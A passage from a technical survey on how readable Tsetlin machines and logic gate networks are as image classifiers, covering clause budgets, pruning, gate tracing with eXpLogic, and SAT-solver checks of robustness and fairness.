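The MNIST machine had 2,500 clauses, shared by all ten classes, and reached 98.5 percent accuracy. It made 150 mistakes, compared with 67 for the machine with 80,000 clauses. The other test used CelebA's portraits, and a machine with 25,000 clauses and windows of 3×3 pixels came within two points of ResNet50.

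The CelebA task was easier than the full benchmark. The machine predicted only seven of the 40 labels, such as "Smiling" and "Male", on a subset that the researchers had balanced. They report that they couldn't use the full dataset because Tsetlin machines are very sensitive to imbalance. The faces were also aligned, so eyes and mouths were in about the same place in every image. Alignment helps the class pictures as well as the accuracy, because averaging over positions does little harm when the positions hardly vary.

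The class pictures for "High Cheekbones" and "Smiling" are nearly the same, while the one for "Male" is the most distinctive. The paper presents this as a way to discover bias in a dataset. Counting how often the labels occur together would reveal the same association without a classifier, but the picture also shows which parts of the face the machine uses.

Photographs with less regular subjects are harder to summarise. For CIFAR-10, Sharma and colleagues drew heatmaps from the clauses with the largest weights, and judged by eye that Drop Clause made the maps follow the objects slightly better. They also showed some of the clauses used to classify one picture of a ship, but had to shorten them. They concede that a clause about many pixels can be hard for people to interpret. Nobody appears to have published such visualisations for a composite of several machines, and the October 2025 paper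 leaves them to future work.

### Compared with a heatmap

Researchers usually explain a convolutional network's decision with a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the image that mattered most. For ResNet50, the CelebA study used FullGrad, which combines gradients from all the network's layers. The study claims that the Tsetlin pictures are more transparent than such heatmaps because they can be traced to actual pixels.

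The Tsetlin pictures contain more information about each pixel than a heatmap. A heatmap marks the mouth as important, while the Tsetlin picture also shows whether the matching clauses required bright or dark pixels there, separately for red, green and blue. Each value in the picture is a sum of known clause weights, so a reader can look up which clauses produced a mark. Gradients instead measure how the output would respond to small changes in the image.

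The paper contains no user study, so it doesn't show whether this helps anyone understand a decision. It compares example pictures from two different classifiers, so some of the differences may reflect what the classifiers learned rather than how the methods display it. The Tsetlin pictures also look convincing partly because they have to agree with the image. A fairer test would show both kinds of explanation and measure how well people can predict the model's answer on new images, or how often they notice that a model relies on the wrong thing.

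There is generally little evidence on the Tsetlin side. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines* (2025) reported that no one had systematically studied feature importance for these machines. In November 2026, Thambawita and colleagues included tools in their library to print rules, map the importance of literals and draw clauses as 10×10 templates. They illustrated the tools with small models, each trained once for five to eight passes, and did not test the tools on readers.

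### Limiting the length of clauses

One way to keep clauses readable is to limit their length. Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues (2023) give each clause a literal budget in *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size*. When a clause has more literals than its budget allows, Type I feedback treats it as false, even if it matches the image. Each of its automata then has a 1/s chance of moving toward exclusion, so the clause gradually loses literals. Type II feedback is unchanged and can still push a clause over the budget for a while.

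They trained machines with 8,000 clauses per class on MNIST, with flat and with sliding clauses, and on CIFAR-2, the version of CIFAR-10 that only separates animals from vehicles. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of literals per clause in brackets:

| Literal budget | MNIST, flat | MNIST, sliding | CIFAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.09 (1.0) | 40.94 (18.6) | 69.82 (30.8) |
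| 2 | 97.42 (1.4) | 60.55 (15.3) | 79.65 (30.1) |
| 4 | 98.34 (3.0) | 95.93 (5.8) | 87.01 (13.5) |
| 8 | 98.40 (5.8) | 99.22 (7.1) | 91.21 (6.8) |
| 16 | 98.42 (10.8) | 99.33 (13.4) | 93.23 (10.8) |
| 64 | 98.33 (33.0) | 99.30 (34.2) | 94.24 (34.1) |
| none | 98.32 (47.7) | 99.28 (40.3) | 94.18 (60.4) |

These are peak accuracies, and each is the lowest peak from five runs. On MNIST, most literals are unnecessary. A budget of eight literals shortens the sliding clauses from 40 to seven and adds only six mistakes. On CIFAR-2, the same budget raises the number of mistakes from 582 to 879, so photographs seem to need longer clauses.

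Very small budgets make sliding clauses longer instead of shorter. With a budget of one literal, the clauses average almost 19. A single literal cannot describe both a useful pattern and its position, so the clauses keep matching images from other classes. Type II feedback then keeps adding literals while Type I feedback keeps removing them, and the clauses never settle.

Shorter clauses are easier to read as text, but not necessarily as pictures. In a machine that sorts news articles, a clause with two or three words can be clearly about football. In an image classifier, a sliding clause with seven literals may use up to four of them to limit its position, leaving as few as three for pixels. A rule such as "ink here, and no ink at these two points" is clear, but a reader would be unlikely to recognise it as part of a 0. The clause with more than 60 literals is too long to remember, but its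 shape is obvious when drawn. Which length is more readable probably depends on whether the reader wants to check a rule or recognise a pattern.

### Using fewer clauses

Using fewer clauses also makes them shorter. Without a literal budget, Abeyrathna and colleagues' flat MNIST machine averaged 47.7 literals per clause with 8,000 clauses per class, but only 4.0 with 250. The total number of literals fell by a factor of about 380, while accuracy fell from 98.32 to 97.04 percent. They suggest that when there are few clauses, each has to stay general.

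The convolutional machine behaves similarly. In the 2019 experiments, cutting the number of clauses per class from 8,000 to 250 lowered MNIST accuracy by about half a percentage point. Much of a large machine therefore serves to correct errors on a small number of difficult images, and a reader may learn nearly as much about how it recognises ordinary digits by studying a smaller one.

*A Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator on a Flexible Substrate*, also from October 2025, goes further because the machine has to fit on a small bendable chip. Its compact version has 20 clauses per class instead of 100, and 559 literals in total instead of 9,200. This version's average accuracy was 89 percent instead of 98.

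Those accuracies are not comparable with the others because the images, which the paper calls MNIST in one place, are handwritten digits of only 8×8 pixels, with 64 bits each instead of 784. Still, the compact model is one of the few that a person could run by hand. At one literal per second, checking all 559 would take just over nine minutes, and adding up the votes of 200 clauses would not take much longer.

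### Pruning literals

A literal budget limits every clause equally. In *ETHEREAL*, Duan, Shafik and Yakovlev (2025) instead try to remove the literals that matter least. They noticed that the clauses of a machine trained on MNIST contain many literals that require pixels near the edge of the image to be blank. Nearly every digit satisfies these literals, so they do no harm and training does little to remove them. For the digit 2, they appeared both in clauses that vote for the class and in clauses that vote against it.

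Their method looks for literals that appear on both sides and excludes them from every clause. It excludes a literal by lowering its automaton's state by N, half the number of states. With N = 4, an automaton in state 8 moves to state 4, just below the boundary for inclusion, and one in state 5 moves to state 1. Ordinary training then continues, and literals that had strong support can quickly return. The method repeats these two steps until training ends.

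On MNIST with 100 clauses per class, the method reduced the average clause from 36.3 literals to 19.4 and lowered accuracy from 95.8 to 95.0 percent. For the digit 2, it removed most of the literals near the image border but kept many near the digit. On eight small datasets, mostly from sensors, it removed up to 87.5 percent of the literals and lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points.

The effect of a literal depends on the other literals in its clause, so Duan and colleagues are not quite right that a literal on both sides cancels out. In the example of vertical and horizontal strokes, "a AND c" votes for "upright" and "a AND b" votes against it, and both clauses depend on pixel a. The method would remove a and rely on further training to put it back, so the retraining is essential.

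In a study of text, *Pruning Literals for Highly Efficient Explainability at Word Level*, Yadav, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) removed the literals that occurred least often across all clauses. They then compared the words important to the machine's classifications with those that crowd workers had marked as important in restaurant reviews. For reviews of about 50 words, similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.69–0.72 to 0.73–0.75 after 40 percent of the literals were pruned. Similarity was about 0.76 among the crowd workers themselves, and about 0.66 between the workers and the neural language model BERT.

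This is evidence that the machine relies on sensible words, but nobody in the study had to read a clause. The score must also partly measure something other than good judgement, since a machine can hardly match human judgement better than people do. For reviews of about 200 words, the pruned machine matched one set of human markings at 0.89, while no two sets of human markings matched at more than 0.86.

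### Do people recognise the clauses?

Only one published study seems to have asked a person to judge image clauses. Abeyrathna and colleagues trained a variant of the Tsetlin machine that sorts unlabelled images into groups, using only the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST. Each group has one clause that supports membership and one that opposes it. A person then decided whether each clause was recognisable:

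| Literal budget | Supporting clauses recognised (%) | Opposing clauses recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 84.9 | 32.2 |
| 800 | 85.5 | 33.0 |
| 1,200 | 88.8 | 39.1 |
| none (1,568) | 86.5 | 33.6 |

The supporting clauses did well, but 0 and 1 are probably the easiest pair of digits to recognise. Only about a third of the opposing clauses were recognisable. This matters because, by default, half the clauses of an ordinary Tsetlin machine vote against their class. The low share is understandable, since a clause that opposes 0 has to match images that are not 0s, and these have no common shape.

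Abeyrathna and colleagues conclude that limiting clauses makes them more interpretable, but the table hardly supports this. For supporting clauses, the best budget scored 2.3 points higher than no budget, which is less than that budget's standard deviation of 2.7 points over five runs. The two smaller budgets did slightly worse than no budget and varied even more, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 7.8 points. All of these budgets are also very large, so the experiment provides no evidence about clauses with eight literals, the length that would make a real difference to a reader.

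The paper does not report how many people judged the clauses or whether they knew which budget each clause came from. Recognising a clause is also easier than using it to predict a Tsetlin machine's answer for an image or to find the machine's mistakes. No published study appears to have tested whether people can do either by reading the clauses.

### Class sums as a measure of trust

The class sum indicates how far to trust a prediction, even for a reader who never looks at a clause. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine*, from July 2025, tested its conversion of class sums into probability scores on artificial data where the correct probabilities are known. The inputs' probabilities of belonging to the class ranged from 100 percent down to zero in steps of 10, and the class sums settled in the same order as those probabilities.

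On CIFAR-10, the raw scores indicated far too much confidence for a machine with 65 percent accuracy, so the paper divides the highest score by the sum of all ten class scores. If two classes score 1 and the other eight score 0.07 each, the result is 1/2.56, or about 0.39.

Something close to this happened with the photograph of a ship for which both "ship" and "automobile" exceeded T. The score after division was 0.389, and the numbers of matching clauses partly explain why. "Ship" had the most clauses voting for it, followed by "automobile" and "frog", and the animal classes had the most clauses voting against them. The clauses gave strong evidence that the picture was not an animal, but little evidence of which vehicle it was. These counts are a more useful summary than a list of the matching clauses, and there are only 20 of them.

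Predictions with a score of at least 0.6 were highly reliable, as described earlier, but accuracy on the other 8,769 images works out to only about 61 percent. If the confident predictions were accepted and a person checked the rest, that person would have to check nearly nine images in ten.

Class sums may also help to detect unfamiliar inputs. In a test with two numerical features, the Tsetlin machine's score moved toward 0.5 in regions without training data, while a small neural network still gave confident predictions there. Detection worked best with a low value of s. With higher values, the clauses included more literals that were constant across the training data, and the scores far from that data tended to rise.

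The number of matching clauses can also reveal weaknesses in the input encoding. The CIFAR-10 images that matched the fewest clauses were blurry and low in contrast. Their colour values fall between the same few thresholds, so many of their thermometer bits are identical, which leaves few differences for the clauses to match. The paper suggests adjusting the contrast before encoding.

The automata keep changing state as long as training continues, so the score for the same image changes from one pass to the next. Averaging the scores over several passes gives a steadier value, but the clauses stored from any single pass will not reproduce that average. Recomputing it exactly requires keeping every version of the machine that contributed to it.

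## Reading a trained network of thousands or millions of gates

A reader can draw a Tsetlin machine's clause as a template of pixels. Most gates in a logic gate network have no such template, because their inputs are the outputs of other gates. To find out what one of these gates detects, a reader has to trace its wires back to the image, and each extra layer doubles the number of wires to follow.

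### What one output gate computes

One of the networks that Petersen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in 2022 has four layers of 12,000 gates each. Each gate has two inputs, so the output of a gate in the last layer depends on at most 2⁴ = 16 input bits and 15 gates, including itself.

At one gate per second, a person can work through those 15 gates for one image in 15 seconds. Finding out what the output gate detects in general takes much longer, because its truth table has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rows. At one row per second, filling in that table would take 18 hours, and filling in the tables for all 12,000 output gates would take about 25 years. With six layers, an output gate can depend on up to 64 input bits. A truth table for 64 bits has 2⁶⁴ rows and would take about 585 billion years to fill in.

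A formula can be much shorter than its truth table. The truth table for an AND of 16 bits has 65,536 rows, but the formula is easy to understand. Such simple formulas are unlikely to be useful in a randomly wired network, however, because the 16 bits come from all over the photograph.

Fojcik and colleagues write each gate as a combination of 1, a, b and ab, which they say makes gates easier to interpret. This is true for a single layer, but multiplying out four layers can produce a formula with 65,536 terms for one output gate, as many as its truth table has rows.

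Each class score then adds up the outputs of 1,200 gates. Each of these gates depends on at most 16 input bits, so together they refer to input bits up to 19,200 times. The image has only 9,216 bits, so each bit contributes to each class score up to about twice on average. A full explanation of the score for "cat" therefore involves most of the image.

### One late gate in a convolutional network

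In LogicTreeNet, a convolutional network from 2024, a single late gate can depend on most of the image. Each of the network's four blocks applies trees of gates in a 3×3 window and then takes the OR of four neighbouring results. Four neighbouring windows cover 4×4 pixels, so each bit from the first block can depend on a region of that size. The second block covers 4×4 of those bits, which lie two pixels apart, so its region is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 pixels wide. The third block's region is 10 + 3 × 4 = 22 pixels wide. The fourth block's region would be 46 pixels wide, but the image border cuts it to 31×31 of the 32×32 pixels.

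The number of gates behind one bit grows much more slowly. Petersen and colleagues let each tree take its inputs from only two channels, and each channel after the first block comes from one earlier kernel. One bit from the fourth block therefore depends on at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 kernels of seven gates each:

| Position in the network | Region of the image behind one bit | Kernels to read, at most | Trainable gates to read, at most |
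|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 4×4 | 1 | 7 |
| After block 2 | 10×10 | 3 | 21 |
| After block 3 | 22×22 | 7 | 49 |
| After block 4 | 31×31 | 15 | 105 |
| After the three final layers | 32×32 | 120 | 847 |

A person could read 105 gates in under two minutes. But the network applies these gates at hundreds of positions, and the ORs between blocks discard which of the four positions matched. A bit from the fourth block would mean something like "somewhere here is a combination of two patterns, each a combination of two smaller patterns somewhere nearby", and so on for four levels.

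The first-block kernels are the parts most likely to be meaningful. Each one depends on eight bits in a 3×3 patch, so its truth table has 256 rows and a program could draw the patches it accepts. The 2024 paper does not show any of them.

### How long a reading takes

The three grades of inspectability separate quickly as networks grow. All of the following networks are traceable:

| Network | Gates | Input behind one output gate, at most | Outputs added per class | Time at one gate per second |
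|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, MNIST | 5,000 | 4 bits | 250 | 83 minutes |
| Four layers, CIFAR-10 | 48,000 | 16 bits | 1,200 | 13 hours |
| Six layers | 384,000 | 64 bits | 6,400 | 4.4 days |
| Largest LogicTreeNet | 61 million | the whole image | about 80,000 | nearly two years |

A person could simulate only the first, and doing so would take an afternoon. These times are for a reader who never stops or makes a mistake.

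Replaying one LogicTreeNet decision would take a reader nearly two years. Reading each kernel only once leaves five to seven million gates, which would take two to three months. Most of these gates are in the final three layers.

File size is a poor guide to how easy a network is to read. The 48,000-gate network takes up only 24 kilobytes, about as much as a dozen pages of plain text. The file stores four bits per gate to identify its function, and a program can regenerate the random wiring from a single number.

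### Counting the kinds of gates

There are too many gates to read individually, so researchers have counted them by type. In the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, Petersen and colleagues found many ANDs, ORs and their negations in the first layer. The second and third layers had more gates that pass on one input, or its negation, and ignore the other. The most common gates in the last layer were XOR and its negation XNOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. Gates with a constant output were rare in the first three layers and absent from the last.

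Given these counts, many output gates in this network must depend on fewer than 16 bits, because each gate that passes on only one input halves the number of bits behind it. The XORs make the network harder to read because changing either input of an XOR always changes its output, so the reader always has to follow both. With an AND, the reader can ignore one input if the other is 0.

LogicTreeNet has even more pass-through gates, because its gates are initialized to pass one input through almost unchanged. In an MNIST network that Petersen and colleagues initialized randomly for comparison, far fewer gates were pass-through after training.

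The mix of gates also depends on the training method. Yousefi and colleagues compared twelve-layer networks trained with and without their random noise. Without noise, the mix changed sharply after the eighth layer, possibly because gates in the earlier layers had not settled on a function. With noise, the mix was much more even across the first eleven layers. The last layer contained many gates that always output 1, the type missing from the last layer in 2022.

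Those constant gates are among the few with an obvious meaning. If "cat" has 40 of them and "dog" has 25, "cat" starts every count 15 votes ahead of "dog". Removing 25 from every class changes no decision. Yousefi and colleagues point out that almost every class has several such gates, so a program could prune them.

Apart from such cases, a histogram of gates cannot explain a decision, because it leaves out the wiring. An XOR that compares two neighbouring pixels on the edge of a wing counts the same as one that compares a pixel of sky with a pixel of grass. Yousefi and colleagues also counted the gates in the last layer separately for each of the ten classes and found nearly identical histograms. Whether the network classifies an image as a frog or a ship must therefore depend on which bits the gates receive.

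### Removing gates that do nothing

Logic synthesis, which chip designers use to shrink circuits, replaces a circuit with a smaller one that gives the same output for every input. For example, suppose a trained network contains these five gates:

- g₁ = a
- g₂ = a OR b
- g₃ = always 1
- g₄ = g₁ AND g₂
- g₅ = g₄ AND g₃

The first gate is a wire, so g₄ is "a AND (a OR b)". This is 1 exactly when a is 1, so g₄ equals a. An AND with a constant 1 changes nothing, so g₅ equals a too. A synthesis program can remove all five gates and connect anything that used g₅ directly to pixel a. It also merges gates that compute the same thing and deletes gates whose output is unused.

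On the largest MNIST LogicTreeNet, this removed 78 percent of the gates that are not part of the final count. Replaying a decision at one gate per second would then take eight days instead of 37.

A smaller circuit is not always easier to read. When the program merges duplicate gates, the remaining gate may contribute to several classes, so a reader can no longer study one class separately. Simplified networks also need their wires listed in full, since a program can't regenerate them from a random seed.

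Ordinary synthesis also misses simplifications that depend on the image encoding. With thermometer bits, the gate "above 0.5 AND NOT above 0.25" is always 0, because any colour value above 0.5 is also above 0.25. A program that treats every input bit as independent keeps this gate. It could remove more gates if it were given the bit combinations that cannot occur, but the 2024 paper does not mention doing this.

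### Tracing one decision

A reader can ignore much of the circuit when tracing its output for a single image. For example, an output gate might compute "g₁ AND NOT g₂", where g₁ is "p OR q" and g₂ is "r AND t". If an image gives p = 1, q = 0, r = 0 and t = 1, then g₁ is 1, g₂ is 0 and the output is 1. The values of p and r are enough to determine this output, so the reader can ignore q and t.

Working backwards, the output is 1 because g₁ is 1 and g₂ is 0. The OR gate, g₁, is 1 because p is 1, and q makes no difference. The AND gate, g₂, is 0 because r is 0, and t makes no difference. Ink at p and blank paper at r are therefore enough to make the output 1.

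eXpLogic, the method of Wormald and colleagues from March 2025, automates a similar search. It starts from the output gates of a class and works back toward the pixels, following only the paths that are active for the image. It tracks a sign for each path and reverses it at gates that negate. When a path reaches a pixel, the sign shows whether the pixel supported the class by being ink or by being blank. The program adds up the signs at each pixel and draws the result as a map.

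They tested it on small networks, made by removing layers and gates for as long as MNIST accuracy stayed above 90 percent. The resulting network had two layers of 2,500 gates and took images cropped to 20×20 pixels. Five such networks averaged 91.2 percent accuracy, about the same as the 91.6 percent that Petersen and colleagues list for linear regression with 4,010 weights. The method has therefore been tried only where a much simpler model does about as well.

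For one correctly classified image of a 2, the map marked 95 of the 400 pixels. Maps of misclassified images were more informative. In an image of an 8 misclassified as a 2, blank pixels in the centre had supported the wrong answer. The predicted class did not always have the most marked pixels. This is possible because a pixel can contribute to several votes or only one.

Wormald and colleagues go too far in describing the marked pixels as the exact set responsible for the decision. If both inputs of an OR gate are 1, both paths are active, even though either input alone would have been enough. An XOR gate has no fixed sign, because whether ink at one pixel helps depends on the other pixel. Signs based on gate type therefore cannot describe XORs correctly, and XORs were the most common gates in the last layer of the 2022 network.

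### Testing the maps

A good explanation should let a reader predict what would change the decision. Wormald and colleagues tested this by gradually altering each image in the direction a map indicates until the predicted class changed. They call the size of this alteration the SwitchDist, and lower is better. For comparison, fully reversing n pixels gives a distance of √n.

| Direction from | Average distance | Images that changed class (%) |
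|---|---|---|
| eXpLogic map of the class | 5.5 | 92.0 |
| eXpLogic map of this image | 5.9 | about 91 |
| Random direction | 7.9 | 92.1 |
| Gradient | 12.8 | 69.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8 | 18.6 |

The last two are standard ways of drawing heatmaps for neural networks, but they did worse than random directions here, so they are weak baselines for a network of gates. The eXpLogic map also clearly improves on the random direction, changing the class with the equivalent of about 35 reversed pixels instead of 62.

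However, the map of the whole class, computed from how often each gate is on across many images of that class, did slightly better than the map of the individual image. The map of a particular 2 therefore adds little to a general map of a 2 when predicting how to change the network's decision on that image. The networks also seem to depend heavily on where there is no ink. Changing only the pixels that supported the class by being blank switched the network's decision on 80 percent of the images, compared with a quarter when changing only those that supported it by being ink.

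### Cutting out one class

Wormald and colleagues also used the backward search to extract a "MiniNet" for each digit, which contains only the gates connected to that digit's outputs. On average it was 86 percent smaller than the full network and 10 percent faster. (The abstract gives 87 and 8 percent.)

Most of this reduction follows from the network having only two layers. Each digit has 250 output gates, fed by at most 500 first-layer gates, so a MiniNet can contain at most 750 of the 5,000 gates, or 15 percent. The same calculation gives a limit of 37.5 percent for four layers of 12,000 gates each and 58 percent for six layers of 64,000. The ten MiniNets together contain more gates than the original network because some first-layer gates appear in more than one MiniNet.

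The MiniNets averaged 94.8 percent accuracy at deciding whether an image shows one particular digit, compared with about 98 percent for the full network. This loss is larger than it looks, because always answering "no" would be right about 90 percent of the time. Nearly a third of the images that the MiniNets classified as their digit showed a different one.

A MiniNet still calculates its class's group sum exactly, so the lost accuracy must come from dropping the comparison with the other nine sums. This limits how much anyone can learn by studying one class at a time. For example, someone looking only at the gates for 7 can't tell whether an image that scores high for 7 scores even higher for 9.

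### Where gates are easy to read

The best argument for gate networks is that they are exact. A neuron's output depends on hundreds of multiplications, and many small weights can add up to a large effect. A gate has only four possible input combinations, so a reader who understands its two inputs understands the gate completely. This exactness also lets solvers prove statements about a whole network.

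Reading a trained network is most useful when the network is small and its inputs have names. In 2022, Petersen and colleagues trained networks of 72 or 144 gates on the MONK's problems, three classic tests with 17 input bits. A person could work through either size of network in under three minutes. The networks averaged 100, 90.9 and 97.7 percent accuracy on the three tests. For predicting income from census data, a network of 1,280 gates reached 84.8 percent accuracy, against 84.9 percent for a neural network.

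Yue and Jha's networks go further in this direction by learning their wiring and the thresholds that turn numbers into bits, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) explains. An input can therefore be a meaningful statement such as "age above 40". *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) calls the finished model a "clear, human-readable logical formula". That is believable for a table with a few dozen columns, although a model may not need gates to be readable there. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, also reached 84.8 percent on the census data, with 234 weights.

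The claim does not hold for photographs, where an input means only that one colour of one pixel passes a threshold. According to Fojcik and colleagues, the earlier networks that learned their wiring for interpretability had at most about 2,000 gates, because larger ones were too slow to train. One possible workaround is to apply the gates to named concepts instead of pixels, as in the LogicCBM model that *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* describes. But something must still detect the concepts, and if a neural network does this, the part that processes the image is no more readable than before.

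### Why large image networks resist reading

Random wiring is the easiest objection to answer, because networks can learn their wiring. In the small MNIST networks of Mommen and colleagues, the learned pairs of pixels carry much more information than random ones. No one seems to have tested whether a person would recognise what the learned pairs detect.

Redundancy is harder to assess. A kernel's seven gates have 28 truth-table rows in total, so two kernels with randomly chosen functions would differ in 14 rows on average. In the widest network that *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* examines, they differed in fewer than two. The kernels were most alike at the first level of gates, which in the first block takes its inputs directly from the image.

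Some of this similarity may come from gates that still just copy one input, since the measure ignores which pixels they copy. If the kernels do repeat each other, the reader has fewer patterns to learn. But it is also harder to tell what any one kernel contributes, because switching it off changes little while its near-copies still work.

Vote counting is the most serious obstacle, and better wiring does not remove it. Suppose "cat" beats "dog" by 640 votes to 600 in the four-layer network. Changing one output gate moves the lead by at most one vote, so no single output gate decided the result. A reader could fully understand any ten of the 640 gates and still not know why the answer was "cat". The largest LogicTreeNet adds up about 80,000 outputs for each class. Petersen and colleagues describe every output as a different piece of evidence. An explanation would have to summarise thousands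 of these outputs, and so would no longer be exact.

Much of the appeal of gates comes from the belief that neurons in ordinary networks mix unrelated meanings, which two studies challenged in late 2026. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reported that after ordinary design improvements to an image classifier, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In November, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that neurons in language models contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. Nobody appears to have tested the gates of an image classifier in the same way, so there is no evidence yet that a typical gate is easier to name than a typical neuron.

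## Using solvers to check what a Boolean classifier does

A trained gate network or Tsetlin machine is a Boolean formula, so a solver can prove statements about it even when it has thousands of votes, too many for a person to follow. For example, a solver could prove that changing any single pixel of an image would not change its class.

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula and either finds values for the variables that make it true or proves that none exist. To check a statement about a classifier, the user writes a formula whose solutions are counterexamples to the statement. If the formula has no solution, the statement holds for every input it covers, including untested inputs.

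### From gates and votes to a formula

SAT solvers take a list of constraints, each of which is an OR of literals. (Solver manuals call these constraints clauses, but a clause in a Tsetlin machine is an AND.) Every gate gets its own variable. The gate g = p AND q becomes three constraints:

- NOT g OR p
- NOT g OR q
- g OR NOT p OR NOT q

The first two prevent g from being 1 when an input is 0, and the third prevents it from being 0 when both inputs are 1. A two-input gate needs at most four constraints, so a network of 48,000 gates needs at most 192,000, not including those for the vote count. Solvers can easily handle that many, since they routinely handle millions of variables and tens of millions of constraints, according to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022).

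The vote count needs extra variables. Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines*, use a running counter. If vᵢ is the output of clause i, the variable r(i, j) means that at least j of the first i clauses are true:

r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) OR (vᵢ AND r(i − 1, j − 1))

One counter counts the votes for the class and another counts the votes against it. The class gets at least as many votes for as against if, for every j, "at least j against" implies "at least j for". With 1,000 clauses on each side, each counter has up to a million variables, so the counters can take up more of the formula than the clauses do.

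For gate networks, *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts each class's output bits, so that 0101 becomes 1100. One class has at least as many votes (1s) as another if its sorted bits have a 1 in every position where the other's do.

### Can one flipped pixel change the class?

The four-clause machine for 2×2 strokes is small enough to check by hand. Its clauses "a AND c" and "b AND d" vote for "upright", "a AND b" and "c AND d" vote against it, and a tie counts as "upright". When only the left column is black, the vote sum is +1.

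The formula for this query gives each pixel a flip variable, allows at most one flip, and requires more votes against than for. A solver can rule out a solution as follows:

1. At least one clause must vote against, so "a AND b" or "c AND d" is true.
2. Suppose it is "a AND b". Pixel b was white, so it must have flipped, and no other pixel can.
3. Pixels a and c are still black, so "a AND c" votes for "upright". Both opposing clauses must now be true to outvote it.
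4. "c AND d" is true only if d flips as well, which would be a second flip.
5. Starting from "c AND d" fails in the same way.

The formula has no solution, so no single flip changes the class. If two flips were allowed, the solver would find a solution that flips b and c, turning the left column into the top row.

The three-gate network for the same task, (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), is less stable because flipping any one pixel of the left column makes one XOR false and changes the answer. Both models classify all four strokes correctly, so their accuracy on the strokes does not show this difference.

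### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of pixels whose values fix the decision, whatever the other pixels are. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, point out that the smallest sets are the most informative, since the whole image is always a sufficient reason for its own class.

For the left column, suppose a and c stay black while b and d can change. The four-clause machine's sum is then

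1 + bd − b − d = (1 − b)(1 − d),

which is never negative. Pixels a and c are therefore a sufficient reason for "upright". No single pixel is enough, because the top row also has a black and d white, and the bottom row also has b white and c black. Two pixels is therefore the minimum.

This smallest reason is not unique. Keeping a black and b white also fixes the answer, as do two other pairs. A person would probably accept "the left column is black" as an explanation, but might be puzzled by "the top row is black, then white". Both are correct, and the solver has no criterion for choosing between them. For the three-gate network, the only sufficient reason is all four pixels.

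On a larger image, a program can start with every pixel and try to drop them one at a time, using the solver to check whether the remaining pixels still fix the class. This takes 784 queries for an MNIST digit and gives a set from which no pixel can be dropped, although a different set might be smaller. Unlike a picture of matched clauses, the result accounts for votes against the class.

### Robustness of Tsetlin machines on MNIST

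Przybysz and colleagues trained flat machines with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 clauses per digit, which reached 97.41, 98.22 and 98.25 percent accuracy. For 200 test images, they asked whether up to one, three or five flipped pixels could change the decision, and gave the solver 300 seconds for each image:

| Flips allowed | 500 clauses | 1,000 clauses | 2,000 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 solved, 171 robust, 0.9 s | 200 solved, 184 robust, 2.8 s | 200 solved, 184 robust, 13.9 s |
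| 3 | 162 solved, 45 robust, 26 s | 57 solved, 29 robust, 106 s | 7 solved, 5 robust, 258 s |
| 5 | 124 solved, 0 robust, 71 s | 12 solved, 0 robust, 269 s | 0 solved |

One flip doesn't require a solver, because a program can run the machine on all 784 altered images. Up to three flips give about 80 million altered images, and up to five give about 2.5 trillion. The solver is therefore most useful for queries that allow more flips, but these are also the queries on which it starts to fail.

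The unsolved images may or may not be robust, so for the smallest machine with three flips, between 45 and 83 of the 200 images are robust.

The experiment also tested each digit's machine separately, as a yes-or-no classifier. The full classifier can still label an image as a 7 when the sum from the machine for 7 falls below zero, as long as the other nine sums are lower. These results therefore do not show whether the predicted digit would change. Proving this would require all ten machines in one formula.

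A solver can also compare two models. Przybysz and colleagues trained two machines on film reviews with the same settings, and both reached 82.53 percent accuracy. The solver showed that they were not equivalent, although they agreed on 99 of 100 test reviews.

### Fairness and robustness of gate networks

Kresse and colleagues checked all pairs of similar inputs instead of only the inputs near a single input. Their formula contains two copies of the network, one for each input in a pair. The solver searches for two similar inputs that the network classifies differently, with its confidence in the first above a threshold κ. Confidence is the winning group sum divided by the total of all group sums, so sums of 60 and 40 give 0.6. In the fairness test, the two inputs describe people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity.

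They used five tabular datasets on subjects such as income and credit, and networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. For each network, they searched for the lowest κ at which no such pair exists. The fairness searches for gender and ethnicity finished within the eight-hour limit except on German Credit, where most networks with more than 100 gates per layer ran out of time. Adding output gates increased the solving time substantially, while adding gates to earlier layers increased it only a little, so the vote count again seems to be the slow part.

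Some of the guarantees were true but applied to no inputs. When Kresse and colleagues allowed larger differences between inputs on one income dataset, the lowest safe κ was higher than the confidence any input could reach. They checked for this, and anyone publishing such a threshold should do the same.

Their formula also rules out impossible thermometer codes, such as 010. Without this rule, the solver could return a counterexample that no real input can produce. Colour images would need the same rule for every colour value.

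The largest of these networks has 900 gates. Wang and colleagues' MNIST network, which reaches 99.38 percent accuracy, uses 251,000 operations, about 280 times as many. Kresse and colleagues left images to future work, and nobody appears to have published solver results for the Wang network or for LogicTreeNet.

### Truth-table networks

Truth-table networks are convolutional neural networks designed for conversion into logic. Each filter takes at most 16 bits and outputs one bit, but uses ordinary decimal weights internally. After training, a program runs each filter on every possible input, at most 65,536 of them, and stores the outputs as a truth table.

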